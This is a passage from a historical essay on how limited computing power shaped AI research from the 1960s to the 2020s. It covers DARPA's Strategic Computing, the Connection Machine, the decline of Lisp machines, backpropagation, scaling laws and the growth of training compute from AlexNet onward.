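| Personal computer | 1993 | A few thousand dollars | 10 MIPS |
| Personal computer | 1997 | A few thousand dollars | Over 100 MIPS |

Alex Roland and Philip Shiman give the speed of the IBM 7090 in their history of DARPA's AI funding, which the essayist Gwern quotes at length in *ARPA and SCI*. *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA's plan for a large research program, gives the speed of the Lisp machine, a computer designed to run Lisp. Moravec gives the later prices and the speeds of the personal computers.

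DARPA's plan also allows an independent check. An expert system of 1983 applied between 50 and 100 rules a second, and applying one rule could take tens of thousands of instructions. If a rule took 20,000 instructions, then a system that applied 50 rules a second was executing

50 × 20,000 = 1 million instructions a second

which is 1 MIPS.

AI machines did get somewhat faster during the plateau. The 7090, on which Edward Feigenbaum started a chemistry program called DENDRAL, ran at well below 1 MIPS. McCarthy put the KL-10 at five times the speed of the KA-10. Intel's 486 ran at 20 MIPS in 1989, so a laboratory that bought new machines that year had already left the plateau. The typical AI machine probably became ten or twenty times faster between 1960 and 1990, while Nordhaus's rates imply that the computing a dollar bought rose about 100,000-fold.

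### Cheaper machines instead of faster ones

When price-performance improves, a laboratory can buy a faster computer for the same money or an equally fast one for less. AI laboratories mostly chose the cheaper computers and bought more of them. At Moravec's prices, a million dollars bought one computer in the 1970s, ten minicomputers in the early 1980s and a hundred workstations in the late 1980s. Total computing power rose a hundredfold, but each program normally ran on one machine, so it ran no faster.

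In his book *Robot*, Moravec blamed falling funding as well as the growing number of machines. Falling funding doesn't fit the 1980s very well, because DARPA planned to increase spending on its new program from $50 million in 1984 to $150 million in 1986, though much of this was for chips and computer design, not AI.

Laboratories had good reason to want more machines because each person got so little of a PDP-10. Moravec estimated in 1978 that sharing cut each user's computing power to a tenth. Writing the program in a fairly efficient high-level language reduced that power by another factor of ten, and running it under an interpreter could reduce it by a further factor of ten.

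An interpreter works out what each line of a program means while the program runs. A compiler translates the program into machine instructions beforehand, so it runs faster. Researchers put up with interpreters and high-level languages because they saved labor, and Moravec agreed that a good Lisp program was much easier to write than the same program in machine code. But the combined losses came to a factor of a thousand, or about fifteen years of progress on his price curve.

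AI got only part of what remained. Danny Hillis, a former student at MIT's AI laboratory, recalled in Web of Stories' *Not realising the importance of our inventions* that people wrote term papers on its million-dollar computer and called it "the million dollar typewriter". They also used it for games and email.

A researcher who moved from a shared PDP-10 to a personal Lisp machine of the same speed had about ten times as much computing as before, but Moravec's charts don't show this gain. The caption of *AI's Sudden Boil*, a chart from 2000, gives 1 MIPS as the power available to each AI program. By Moravec's own 1978 figures, a program on a shared PDP-10 got only about a tenth of that. The plateau in the charts fairly describes the machines but understates what individual researchers gained.

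DARPA's planners took a similar view and considered trained people the scarcest resource. Although their program was meant to produce much faster computers, in its first two years they intended to give more people in the research groups existing standard machines for symbolic AI.

Some researchers had far less than 1 MIPS to themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, who later did much to make neural networks succeed, arrived at Edinburgh as a graduate student in 1972. He recalled in an interview about the university's AI history (Galanos and Hinton, 2024) that about 40 researchers shared a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, or 1.6 kilobytes each. Another 128 kilobytes arrived in about 1973, bringing the total to 192 kilobytes, or nearly 5 each. Hinton joked to Tom Mitchell on the podcast series *Machine Learning* that the 192 kilobytes were "only shared by forty people". A disk of about two megabytes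 held whatever didn't fit in memory.

The old memory consisted of tiny magnetic rings threaded onto wires by hand, and it filled several units the size of filing cabinets. Hinton went into the computer room expecting dozens more of these units. The new memory, with twice the capacity, was a single board in a cupboard under the control terminal. It clearly demonstrated how fast electronics was improving, but it did not speed up the processor, on which his first neural network had run for hours.

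Moravec estimated that the largest scientific computers of the late 1970s were about 100 times as fast as a KA-10 and cost about 20 times its original price. Chess programmers got time on these machines because computer companies liked the prestige, but most other AI researchers got none.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) questioned Moravec's argument that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. He asked whether Moravec meant the hardware of the median researcher. If a few people with the fastest machines could make the discoveries for everyone else, the speed of a typical workstation wouldn't matter much. Moravec could have replied that even the fastest machines had only about one ten-thousandth of the computing power he estimated for the brain. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the plateau less important, because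 on his numbers AI in the 1970s would have fallen far short of human abilities even if every laboratory had owned a supercomputer.

### Did researchers hide the shortage?

Moravec complained in 1978 that the field had "swept under the rug" the possibility that its computers were vastly too weak. Among his explanations were wishful thinking, fear of losing funding, and a feeling that nobody could do anything about it anyway. He thought that laboratories had, as a result, settled for weaker computers than they could have had.

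Researchers had an incentive to play down the need for more computing power. Agencies usually pay for results within a few years, and a researcher who said that the work needed a million times more computing gave them a reason to wait. Lighthill's report had shown British researchers how much damage a pessimistic assessment could do. Minsky and Papert argued that knowledge mattered more than computing power in a proposal to ARPA, as DARPA was then called, where that was the more convenient view. But Minsky still held it decades later, when he wasn't asking for a grant, so he probably believed it.

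There is also some evidence about how people wrote funding documents. Roland and Shiman asked people at DARPA to name any Strategic Computing program document that historians could take at face value. The DARPA people couldn't think of one, and said that all the documents distorted reality in pursuit of some greater good. This makes Moravec's suspicion more believable, but it isn't evidence that anyone concealed this particular fact.

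Edinburgh's researchers, however, openly asked for a PDP-10 in the early 1970s. This is only weak counterevidence, because asking a funder for the next machine up is much safer than saying you need a million of them.

The best evidence against the charge comes from 1983, when DARPA announced the shortage itself. Its planners wrote that a lack of adequate hardware had "severely constrained" progress in vision for navigation. They described a university robot that needed 15 minutes of computing for every meter it moved. At a walking pace a person covers a meter in about 0.7 seconds, so the computer was too slow by a factor of about

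900 / 0.7 ≈ 1,300

and that was only for avoiding obstacles in a corridor. For a vehicle that could do reconnaissance outdoors, they estimated that vision would take a trillion operations a second and that computers had to become a million times faster. The second figure doesn't follow from the comparison they made, because they put affordable machines at just under 100 million operations a second, which leaves a gap of a little over 10,000. It does fit a machine of 1 MIPS, and it is the same factor that Moravec had reached from the brain. A Defense Science Board task force on AI also noted that autonomous vehicles would need massive amounts of computing in small packages.

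DARPA expected to spend about $600 million on the program in its first five years. Clearly, researchers could by then tell a funder that they lacked computing power, as long as they also offered a plan to get more. Hardly anyone in AI had such a plan in the mid-1970s, so the DARPA document doesn't show that Moravec was wrong about those years. His charge is plausible for the 1970s, but nobody has produced a letter or memo in which a researcher admits to it.

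### Research as if computing stood still

Researchers could have neglected hardware without hiding anything, simply by planning for the computers they had. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, made this argument about the whole history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he wrote that most AI research had proceeded "as if the computation available to the agent were constant".

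He argues that if the amount of computing is fixed, about the only way to improve a program is to build in more of what people know about the problem. This always helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, far more computing becomes available. Simple methods that can use it, mainly search and learning, then overtake the programs full of human knowledge. Those programs tend to be too complicated to benefit much from faster hardware, and the people who built them have a stake in their approach.

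Besides chess, Sutton cites a speech recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s. Many entrants used detailed knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which estimate from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another and how each is likely to be pronounced. These models needed much more computation, but according to Sutton they beat the knowledge-based methods and gradually changed all of natural language processing.

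For the 1970s, however, the assumption that Sutton criticizes was close to the truth. On Nordhaus's rates, price-performance would have improved about threefold over a five-year project that started in 1975, and fortyfold over one that started in 1985. A laboratory that used the gain to buy cheaper machines might have seen no increase in speed. Graduate students made a sensible choice when they built in human knowledge because their computers weren't going to change before their theses were due. The mistake was collective, and only people who planned for decades, such as funders and the heads of large laboratories, could have corrected it.

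Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, disagreed within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that Sutton was counting only one kind of human effort. People designed the image-recognition networks that Sutton admired to recognize an object wherever it appears in the picture. Making a network learn that from examples would multiply the computation many times over. People also choose the training procedure and label millions of pictures, and Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out.

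Brooks's other main objection was that training the largest networks had become too expensive for individuals and even large university departments, which he thought unsustainable. Moore's law was slowing, and since about 2006 improvements to chips had no longer kept their power use down. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 watts for a human brain.

Brooks was right that the successful methods contain a lot of human design, but this is compatible with most of what Sutton said. Sutton wanted people to design general methods of learning and search instead of writing down what they knew about chess or faces. Brooks's warning about cost has held up less well. Companies have spent far more on training since 2019, and AI has kept improving. Universities can't afford to compete, much as most AI researchers in the 1970s couldn't get time on the fastest computers.

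Sutton has since described the lesson modestly. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called it an empirical observation about one seventy-year period and said it might not apply to the next seventy years. He wasn't sure that large language models were a clean example of it. They use enormous amounts of computing, but they also absorb a great deal of human knowledge from text.

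### Attempts to get ahead of the curve

In the 1980s two governments tried to give AI much faster computers than the market provided. Japan's Fifth Generation project began in 1982 and was to last ten years. Its planners wanted computers that carried out logical deductions directly, with many processors working at once. They aimed for between 100 million and a billion deductions a second, at least a thousand times the speed of a typical workstation.

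The project produced working parallel machines, but not the intelligent computers its publicity had led people to expect. Gwern reports that most Western evaluations call it a failure, or at least not very productive. It probably had more effect abroad. A policy paper from the 1980s in the Nautilus Institute's collection (2012) credits Japan's computer projects with drawing the world's attention to faster machines, and lists research programs in Britain, France, West Germany and the United States. DARPA used the Japanese threat to persuade Congress to pay for Strategic Computing.

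DARPA built its plan around three military applications: a vehicle that drove itself, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage a naval battle. For each task, the planners scaled up from laboratory programs to estimate how much computing it would need:

| Task | Estimated requirement (instructions or operations a second) |
|---|---|
| Understanding typed English in the battle system | 1 billion |
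| The battle system's expert systems | 10 billion |
| Recognizing a 10,000-word vocabulary from any speaker | 20 billion |
| Vision for a vehicle at up to 60 km/h | 10 to 100 billion |
| Vision for the vehicle's long-range goals | 1 trillion |

The most powerful conventional computers of 1983 ran at 30 to 40 MIPS. DARPA expected better circuits to make single-processor machines at most 20 to 30% faster each year. At that rate, a 35 MIPS machine would have taken 22 to 31 years to reach even 10 billion instructions a second. The vehicle's computers also had to fit in 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt. The planners therefore bet on parallel computers with around a thousand processors. They wanted a signal-processing machine to reach a billion operations a second by 1986 and a trillion by the end of the decade.

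Strategic Computing ran for ten years and cost about a billion dollars. Roland and Shiman concluded that it never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, though it had some remarkable technical successes. Parallel computers worked and found customers, and speech recognition based on hidden Markov models became useful. A program that planned military logistics reportedly saved more money during the 1991 Gulf War than all of Strategic Computing had cost.

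The expert systems did badly for reasons other than slow hardware. DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules. MYCIN's 475 rules had taken twenty person-years to write, and at that rate 30,000 would have taken about 1,260 person-years. Better tools could have reduced the labor, but nobody found a way to make so many rules work together reliably. Gwern points out that computers eventually far exceeded the promised speeds, but expert systems still couldn't do much with the extra power. This is good evidence for McCarthy's view that ideas were missing.

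The vehicles are better evidence for Moravec's view. Their vision programs needed so much computing that they could keep up only with small black-and-white pictures. But slight changes in the road also confused them, so these programs too were poor as well as slow. Gwern judges that AI had neither enough computing power nor methods that could have used it.

### The Connection Machine and Amdahl's law

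The Connection Machine was the boldest of the computers that DARPA supported. Hillis, whose doctoral work Minsky supervised, designed it at MIT and co-founded a company called Thinking Machines in 1983 to build it. Like Moravec in 1976, he imagined a million small processors working together. The first model, finished in the mid-1980s, had 65,536 simple processors that each handled one bit at a time.

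Many engineers told Hillis that it couldn't work because of Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl, a designer of IBM mainframes, had put forward in 1967. Some of the work in almost any program has to happen one step after another, and extra processors don't speed that part up. If this serial part takes a share s of the running time on one processor, then N processors speed up the whole program by

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

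DARPA's planners mentioned, as an illustration, a computer whose 100 processors ran 50 times as fast as one. The formula gives that result when just 1% of the work is serial:

1 / (0.01 + 0.99 / 100) ≈ 50

Suppose that when a program runs on one processor, 1% of the time goes to steps that can't be divided among several. A computer with 100 processors would run that program only about 50 times as fast, wasting about half of its capacity. The Connection Machine's 65,536 processors would run it just under 100 times as fast, and no number of processors could make it more than 100 times as fast.

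Hillis said in Web of Stories' *Proving Amdahl's Law wrong* that he only later understood the flaw in this objection. It assumes that people use a bigger computer to solve the same problem. In practice they solve bigger problems, and most of the added work can happen in parallel. Suppose the program takes 100 seconds on one processor, of which 1 second is serial. Now make the data 1,000 times larger, and assume that the serial part still takes 1 second:

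| | Original problem | 1,000 times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Serial part | 1 second | 1 second |
| Parallel part on one processor | 99 seconds | 99,000 seconds |
| Total on one processor | 100 seconds | 27.5 hours |
| Total on 65,536 processors | 1.0 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Speed-up | 100 | 39,000 |

Amdahl's formula is still correct, but the serial fraction s has fallen from 1% to about 0.001%. The argument doesn't help someone who needs an answer to the same small problem sooner, and it fails if the serial part grows with the data. Hillis thought such exceptions were rare among really hard problems. Simulations and neural networks have a lot of data to spread over the processors.

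Hillis had designed the machine with neural networks in mind. Some people used it for that, but most customers wanted to look for oil or design aircraft. He later judged that it had been too slow for neural networks by "a factor of a thousand, maybe a million", though he thought the basic design was right. If computers double in speed every 18 months, they take 15 to 30 years to become that much faster. Thinking Machines went bankrupt in 1994, and the parallel computers that followed mostly used ordinary, much more powerful processors.

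### How workstations overtook Lisp machines

Lisp machines were a less ambitious way of getting more from the available hardware. A Lisp program doesn't usually declare whether an item will be a number, a word or a list, so the computer has to check before each operation. It also has to keep finding and reusing memory that the program no longer needs. A Lisp machine attached a label to every item and checked the label in hardware while carrying out the operation. It also had special support for recovering memory. Researchers at MIT's AI laboratory developed the design, and two new companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold it.

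In 1983, Lisp machines were good value because they ran Lisp better than ordinary computers did for the same money. DARPA expected that conventional improvements and better chips would eventually make Lisp machines about 50 times faster.

But from the mid-1980s ordinary microprocessors improved by more than 50% a year, much faster than before. Their makers could spread the cost of a new design over many buyers, while Lisp machines had a small market. Suppose that special hardware runs Lisp five times faster than ordinary chips do, that ordinary chips double in speed every 18 months, and that a small company can double the speed of its own design only every three years. The special hardware's advantage then halves every three years and disappears in about seven.

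In 1989 Sun Microsystems released a workstation rated at 12.5 MIPS for about $9,000. Comparing MIPS slightly overstates its speed relative to a Lisp machine, because one instruction on a Lisp machine could do more work. But the workstation cost about a tenth as much as a Lisp machine and could run everything else a laboratory needed. Better Lisp compilers also reduced the benefit of special hardware. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in the late 1980s, and Symbolics went bankrupt in 1993. Ordinary processors overtook Japan's special-purpose machines in the same way.

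The move to workstations and personal computers also ended the plateau. As long as cheaper classes of computer kept appearing, laboratories could use each hardware improvement to buy less expensive machines for more people instead of faster ones. By 1990 an AI researcher could have a computer for a few thousand dollars, and there was little to gain from spending less. Moravec's charts show the price leveling off that year and the speed then doubling annually, to 1,000 MIPS in 2000. The speed available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold in those ten years, after growing only tenfold or twentyfold in the previous thirty.

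## Neural networks and the computing power they turned out to need

Neural networks eventually gained the most from faster computers, but few AI researchers of the 1970s and 1980s took them seriously. Geoffrey Hinton told Mitchell that when he was a graduate student at Edinburgh, almost everyone there thought neural networks were nonsense, and his supervisor spent five years trying to talk him out of them. In 1986 Hinton and two colleagues published experiments with a training method called backpropagation, which developers still use. Their networks were tiny, and a network trained this way did not transform computer vision until 2012.

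### How backpropagation works

The early neural networks of the 1950s, called perceptrons, had a single layer of trainable units. Each unit multiplied every input by a weight (the strength of its connection), added the results, and switched on if the total was above a threshold. Mitchell (2026) recounts in his lecture *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* how a book by Minsky and Papert largely stopped this work at the end of the 1960s. They proved that a single layer can't represent many simple functions.

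One of these functions is "exclusive or", where the unit should switch on if exactly one of its two inputs is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t:

1. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so t is at least 0.
2. With only one input on, the unit must switch on, so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than t.
3. With both inputs on, the total is w₁ + w₂. This is more than 2t, and therefore more than t, so the unit switches on when it should stay off.

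An extra unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, solves the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are on, and a strong negative connection then turns the output off. Hidden units were difficult to train because the examples show what the output should be but not what the hidden units should do.

Backpropagation works this out from the errors in the output. Hinton says that several groups had already invented it. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, showed that hidden units trained this way come to represent important features of a task. The procedure has four steps:

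1. Give the network an example and calculate its outputs, layer by layer.
2. Measure the error, for instance as E = ½ Σ (y − d)², where y is each actual output and d is the desired one.
3. Work backwards from the outputs, using the chain rule of calculus, to find how much E would change if each weight changed slightly.
4. Change every weight a little in the direction that reduces E, then repeat with more examples.

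A cruder method than backpropagation is to change one weight slightly, run the network again and see whether the error falls. In a network with 10,000 weights, this takes 10,000 runs, while backpropagation gets the same information with about as much computation as three runs.

Calculating the outputs takes about two arithmetic operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards takes about four. Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a network, is therefore

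training compute ≈ 6 × connections × examples × passes through the examples

The computing needed to train a neural network is proportional to the size of the network times the number of examples. This is not a combinatorial explosion, but a network a thousand times larger that learns from a thousand times as many examples still needs a million times the computing.

### Three networks of the 1980s

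Hinton tested backpropagation on two family trees, one English and one Italian. He turned the trees into three-part facts, such as a person, the relationship "father" and the father's name. The network received the first two parts and had to predict the third.

The network represented each person by six numbers, which the training procedure chose. Hinton also shrank all the weights slightly at each training step, which removed those the network didn't need and made the six numbers easier to interpret. They encoded the person's nationality, generation and branch of the family. The network had learned, for example, that an uncle is one generation older than his niece or nephew, although nobody had programmed the concept of a generation into it.

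Hinton now calls this a "tiny language model", because large language models also turn words into lists of numbers and use those numbers to predict the next word. A referee later told him that this example had persuaded *Nature* to publish the 1986 paper.

Hinton remembers having 112 facts, 104 for training and 8 for testing. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes slightly fewer. Its two trees gave 52 facts each, and Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 and tested it on the other 4.

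NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described in 1987, learned to read English aloud. It took as input each letter together with the three letters on either side and chose a speech sound, which a synthesizer then played. After 50 passes through a 1,024-word text, it got 95% of the sounds right on that text and 78% on new text from the same speaker.

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a network to read handwritten digits from zip codes on American mail. The network had 64,660 connections but fewer than 10,000 separate weights, because units that detected the same feature in different parts of the image shared weights. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network then misread 5% of new digits.

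The formula gives rough figures for the training compute of all three:

| Network | Connections | Training examples | Passes | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family trees, 1986 | About 600 | 100 facts | 1,500 | 5 × 10^8 |
| NETtalk, 1987 | About 18,600 | About 5,000 letters | 50 | 3 × 10^10 |
| LeCun's digit reader, 1989 | About 65,000 | 7,291 digits | 23 | 6.5 × 10^10 |

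LeCun's computer therefore did about 250,000 useful operations a second. At that speed the family trees would have taken a little over half an hour.

These results interested people but did not convince them. Hinton recalls that computer vision specialists dismissed the digit reader as "not real vision" and said the method would never work on detailed photographs. They had seen it succeed only on small problems, so their doubts were reasonable.

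### What the researchers say they missed

After the *Nature* paper, Hinton and his colleagues thought they could solve everything by collecting a lot of training data and running backpropagation. He now thinks they were basically right about the method but had no idea how much data and computing power it needed. When Mitchell mentioned the long wait for both, Hinton added, "not realizing that that was the main problem".

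Researchers had other explanations for slow progress, including that backpropagation might be the wrong method. Hinton thought so for a while. He withdrew as an author of the books that did much to popularize it because he preferred Boltzmann machines, networks whose units switch on and off at random until they settle into a likely pattern. He considers this a mistake. Because there were several learning methods to choose from, a disappointing result seemed like a reason to try another method rather than wait for a computer a million times faster.

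The journalist Robert Wright interviewed Hinton in 1983 for an article in *The Wilson Quarterly*. Wright (2026) recalls in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, an excerpt from his book, that Hinton talked enthusiastically about "massive parallelism", meaning many simple units working at once. Wright assumed, as he says most people in AI did, that programmers would have to build the meanings of words into a machine. Large language models learn them from text instead, and Wright isn't sure that even Hinton foresaw this.

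His account is about how machines acquire meaning and leaves out whether Hinton had thought about the growth of computing. It suggests that in 1983 Hinton could have foreseen much faster computers without knowing what they would be good for. Hinton says that even after neural networks succeeded at speech and vision, he and his colleagues didn't really expect them to work for language, although their first impressive example, the family trees, had been a small language problem.

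Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, thought computing power was the obstacle. In 1990, as an undergraduate, he wrote a thesis on training neural networks with many processors at once. He explained in Patel's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* that he compared two methods. In one, each processor trained its own copy of the network on different examples. In the other, each processor held a different part of the network, and the examples passed from one processor to the next.

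Dean hoped the extra processors would let him train really impressive networks. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Dean (2022) wrote that he had expected 64 processors to be enough, but that neural networks had needed about a million times more computing power than the computers of 1990 offered. He has given different figures elsewhere. He told Patel that the machine had 32 processors, and in *Jeff Dean on Building Intelligent Systems with Large Scale Deep Learning* he put the shortfall at a hundred thousand times.

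Dean says that Moore's law closed the gap by about 2008. At Nordhaus's rates, the computing that a dollar bought rose about 33,000-fold between 1990 and 2006, and would have risen about 100,000-fold by 2008 if the pace had continued, which matches Dean's lower figure. Reaching his higher figure, a million-fold, also required graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed to draw video games. Dean's essay cites researchers who used GPUs to speed up neural networks nearly 20-fold in 2004 and other learning programs by as much as 73-fold in 2008.

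Dean has since described a further mistake. In December 2025, the investor Jordan Jacobs moderated a public conversation between Dean and Hinton at the NeurIPS machine learning conference (Jacobs 2025, *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*). According to TeamDay's summary, *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, Dean called it "a huge mistake" that he hadn't made the network larger as he added processors. Using 32 processors to train the same network only produces it sooner, by up to 32 times. Danny Hillis had learned from the Connection Machine that a parallel computer is most useful on a bigger problem.

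In the same conversation, TeamDay reports, Hinton said he hadn't fully understood until 2014 that bigger networks work better. His students had produced the most famous demonstration of this two years earlier.

These recollections all come from people whose approach won, and they may make the need for more computing power look more obvious than it was. But Hinton and Dean are describing their own errors, so they are more believable on this point than if they had claimed foresight.

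### Why small experiments hid the effect

Researchers can now measure how a network's errors fall as its training compute rises. The usual finding is a power law:

error ∝ C^(−α)

where C is training compute and α is a small positive number. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that α was about 0.05 for language models when the developer divided the computing sensibly between a larger network and more training. Their measure of error, called loss, is low when the model gives a high probability to the word or piece of a word that actually comes next.

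| Increase in training compute | Fall in error if α = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3% |
| 10-fold | 11% |
| 64-fold | 19% |
| Million-fold | 50% |
| Billion-fold | 65% |

If the same exponent had applied in 1990, a 64-processor machine would have reduced the error by less than a fifth, even with a suitably larger network. This is only an illustration, since Kaplan's team measured modern language models. An improvement of that size is easy to miss in a small experiment, since one lucky guess on an eight-question test changes the score by 12.5 percentage points.

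Experimenters who increased only the size of the network or only the number of examples would have seen even less. A larger network trained on the same 100 facts can memorize them without learning anything more general, and a tiny network soon stops benefiting from more examples. The steady improvement appears only when network and data grow together, which takes more computing. Kaplan's team could follow the trend across more than seven orders of magnitude of computing, while a 1980s laboratory could have covered a few at most.

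Some researchers did extrapolate from small experiments. In 1993, to avoid wasting scarce computer time, Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Laboratories fitted power laws to the errors of classifiers trained on small sets of examples and used them to predict which would do best on a large set. They predicted how a given classifier would improve with more data, but did not estimate how much AI would improve with a million times more computing.

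Later work has revised Kaplan's results. He and his colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra computing on larger networks. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the size of the network and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion words and pieces of words. It outperformed Gopher, which had four times as many weights but had learned from about a fifth as much text, for roughly the same training compute. Hoffmann's team fitted this formula:

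loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the amount of text. The 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable the text is even for a perfect model, so no amount of computing can remove it. A million-fold increase in computing, divided in the best way between N and D, reduces the rest of the loss about eightfold. For example, going from 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^24 operations lowers the total loss from about 3.1 to 1.9. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reanalyzed the data in 2024 and found that these constants fitted it poorly. With their corrected values, the same increase reduces the rest of the loss about twelvefold.

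The total loss therefore falls by somewhat less than half, much as Kaplan's exponent implies, but this understates the improvement because loss is logarithmic. A loss of 3.1 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 22 equally likely words, and a loss of 1.9 to choosing among about 7.

Small errors also accumulate over a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A program that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds

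0.95^100 ≈ 0.6% of the time

while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time succeeds

0.995^100 ≈ 61% of the time

The first program looks as if it can't do the task at all. The second usually can, although the only difference is a lower error rate on each step.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues listed many tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Steady progress looks sudden if a test gives credit only for completely correct answers, and gradual if the test gives partial credit. This explains the shape of the curves well, but someone who needs the whole answer to be right still gets nothing useful from the small model, so there is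 a real change in what people can do with the larger one.

A reliable scaling law would therefore have let the forecasters of the 1970s predict that error would halve, but not which abilities would appear along the way.

### AlexNet

In 2009 Hinton told an audience of about a thousand machine learning researchers to buy Nvidia's GPUs, because the chips would run their programs about thirty times as fast. He then asked Nvidia for a free GPU, and the company declined. That year his group's neural network recognized speech sounds slightly better than the best existing systems. Speech had an advantage over vision because DARPA's speech program had left researchers with millions of recorded examples.

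Fei-Fei Li and colleagues assembled a comparable collection for vision, a set of labeled photographs called ImageNet, which became the basis of an annual competition. Hinton recalls that LeCun saw a neural network could win, but none of the students and postdocs in LeCun's laboratory wanted to try. Hinton's student Ilya Sutskever came to the same conclusion and recruited another student, Alex Krizhevsky, who was unusually good at programming GPUs. Hinton bought Krizhevsky two GPUs, and he trained the network in his bedroom.

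The result, known as AlexNet, had about 60 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million photographs over five or six days. In the 2012 competition, a program could make five guesses for each picture. The best conventional systems missed the right answer about 25% of the time, and AlexNet missed it 15 or 16% of the time. Hinton says that some of his strongest opponents admitted he had been right after seeing the figures, and that one of them had a better network within about a year.

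Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 operations, roughly seven million times as many as LeCun's digit reader. LeCun's workstation would have needed about 60,000 years to do them, which helps explain why nobody trained such a network in 1989, however well researchers understood backpropagation.

Running the finished network takes much less computation, about 1.5 billion operations for one photograph. LeCun's workstation would have needed about an hour and a half, if it could have fetched the weights from disk quickly enough. AlexNet would therefore have passed McCarthy's overnight test for vision programs on a computer of the 1980s, but the test applies only to running a program, and finding this program through training took hundreds of millions of times more computation.

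### Training compute since 1986

Until about 2010, the training compute of notable AI systems doubled roughly every 20 months, close to the pace of Moore's law, according to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues (2022). It has grown much faster since then, by a factor of four to five a year according to a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI.

| System | Year | Training compute (operations) | Compared with the family trees |
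|---|---|---|---|
| Family trees | 1986 | 5 × 10^8 | 1 |
| LeCun's digit reader | 1989 | 6.5 × 10^10 | About 100 |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | A billion |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^16 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^18 |

The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are Epoch AI's estimates, because OpenAI and xAI have not published the totals. If growth has continued at the same rate, the largest training runs of 2026 use several times as much computing power as Grok 4's did.

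Moore's law alone would not have predicted a factor of 10^18. Over the 39 years from 1986 to 2025, doubling every two years gives a factor of about 740,000, and doubling every 18 months gives about 67 million. Part of the discrepancy arises because the starting point, the family trees, was a small demonstration that could have run in minutes or hours on an ordinary computer. A determined laboratory could have done much more in 1986.

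Most of the rest comes from higher spending and from hardware built for this kind of arithmetic. Krizhevsky used two GPUs, while xAI used a cluster of about 200,000. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, then compute per dollar grew about 1.9-fold a year, and spending accounted for more than half of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

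Nobody extrapolating transistor prices in the 1970s would have included the later growth in spending on neural networks. Moravec came closest, since he argued for spending millions of dollars on a single machine. But companies were willing to spend hundreds of millions only after smaller networks had proved worth the money, so hardware had to improve first.

### How much was due to data and new methods

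Between 1986 and 2012, and since then, neural networks gained far more data as well as more computing power, and researchers found better ways to build and train them. Hinton mentions better kinds of units and ways to stop a network from memorizing its examples, and says that "things like transformers had to be invented" to make the approach really efficient. A transformer is a network design from 2017 that lets a model relate each word to all the earlier ones at once. Dean has also stressed ideas alongside scale, and the notes to his interview in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* describe the gains from hardware, systems and new methods as multiplying together.

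The case for the importance of data is strong in computer vision. AlexNet needed ImageNet's labeled photographs to learn from, and faster chips could not have supplied the labels. Cheap hardware helped indirectly, because it contributed to the growth of the web, where ImageNet's photographs came from.

Language gives a cleaner test, because Google had an enormous amount of text long before it had large language models. Dean told Patel that in 2007 a translation system there used statistics from two trillion words. Chinchilla, fifteen years later, learned from less text than that. The translation system counted how often each sequence of up to five words occurred. It was very useful for translation, but Noam Shazeer, who worked on language models at Google and later co-invented the transformer, said he never thought such counts would turn into artificial intelligence. Training Chinchilla took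 about 6 × 10^23 operations, a million times as many as AlexNet needed. Researchers in 2007 had the text but still lacked both the computing power and the method.

Andrej Karpathy, a former student of Li's, tried to separate these causes in *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now* (2022). He rebuilt LeCun's digit reader and trained it on a similar set of digits. Training, which had taken LeCun three days, took about 90 seconds on a laptop, and the network misread 4.1% of new digits. Karpathy then added methods developed since 1989, without making the network larger, and the error fell to 1.6%. Training it on about seven times as many examples lowered the error to about 1.25%.

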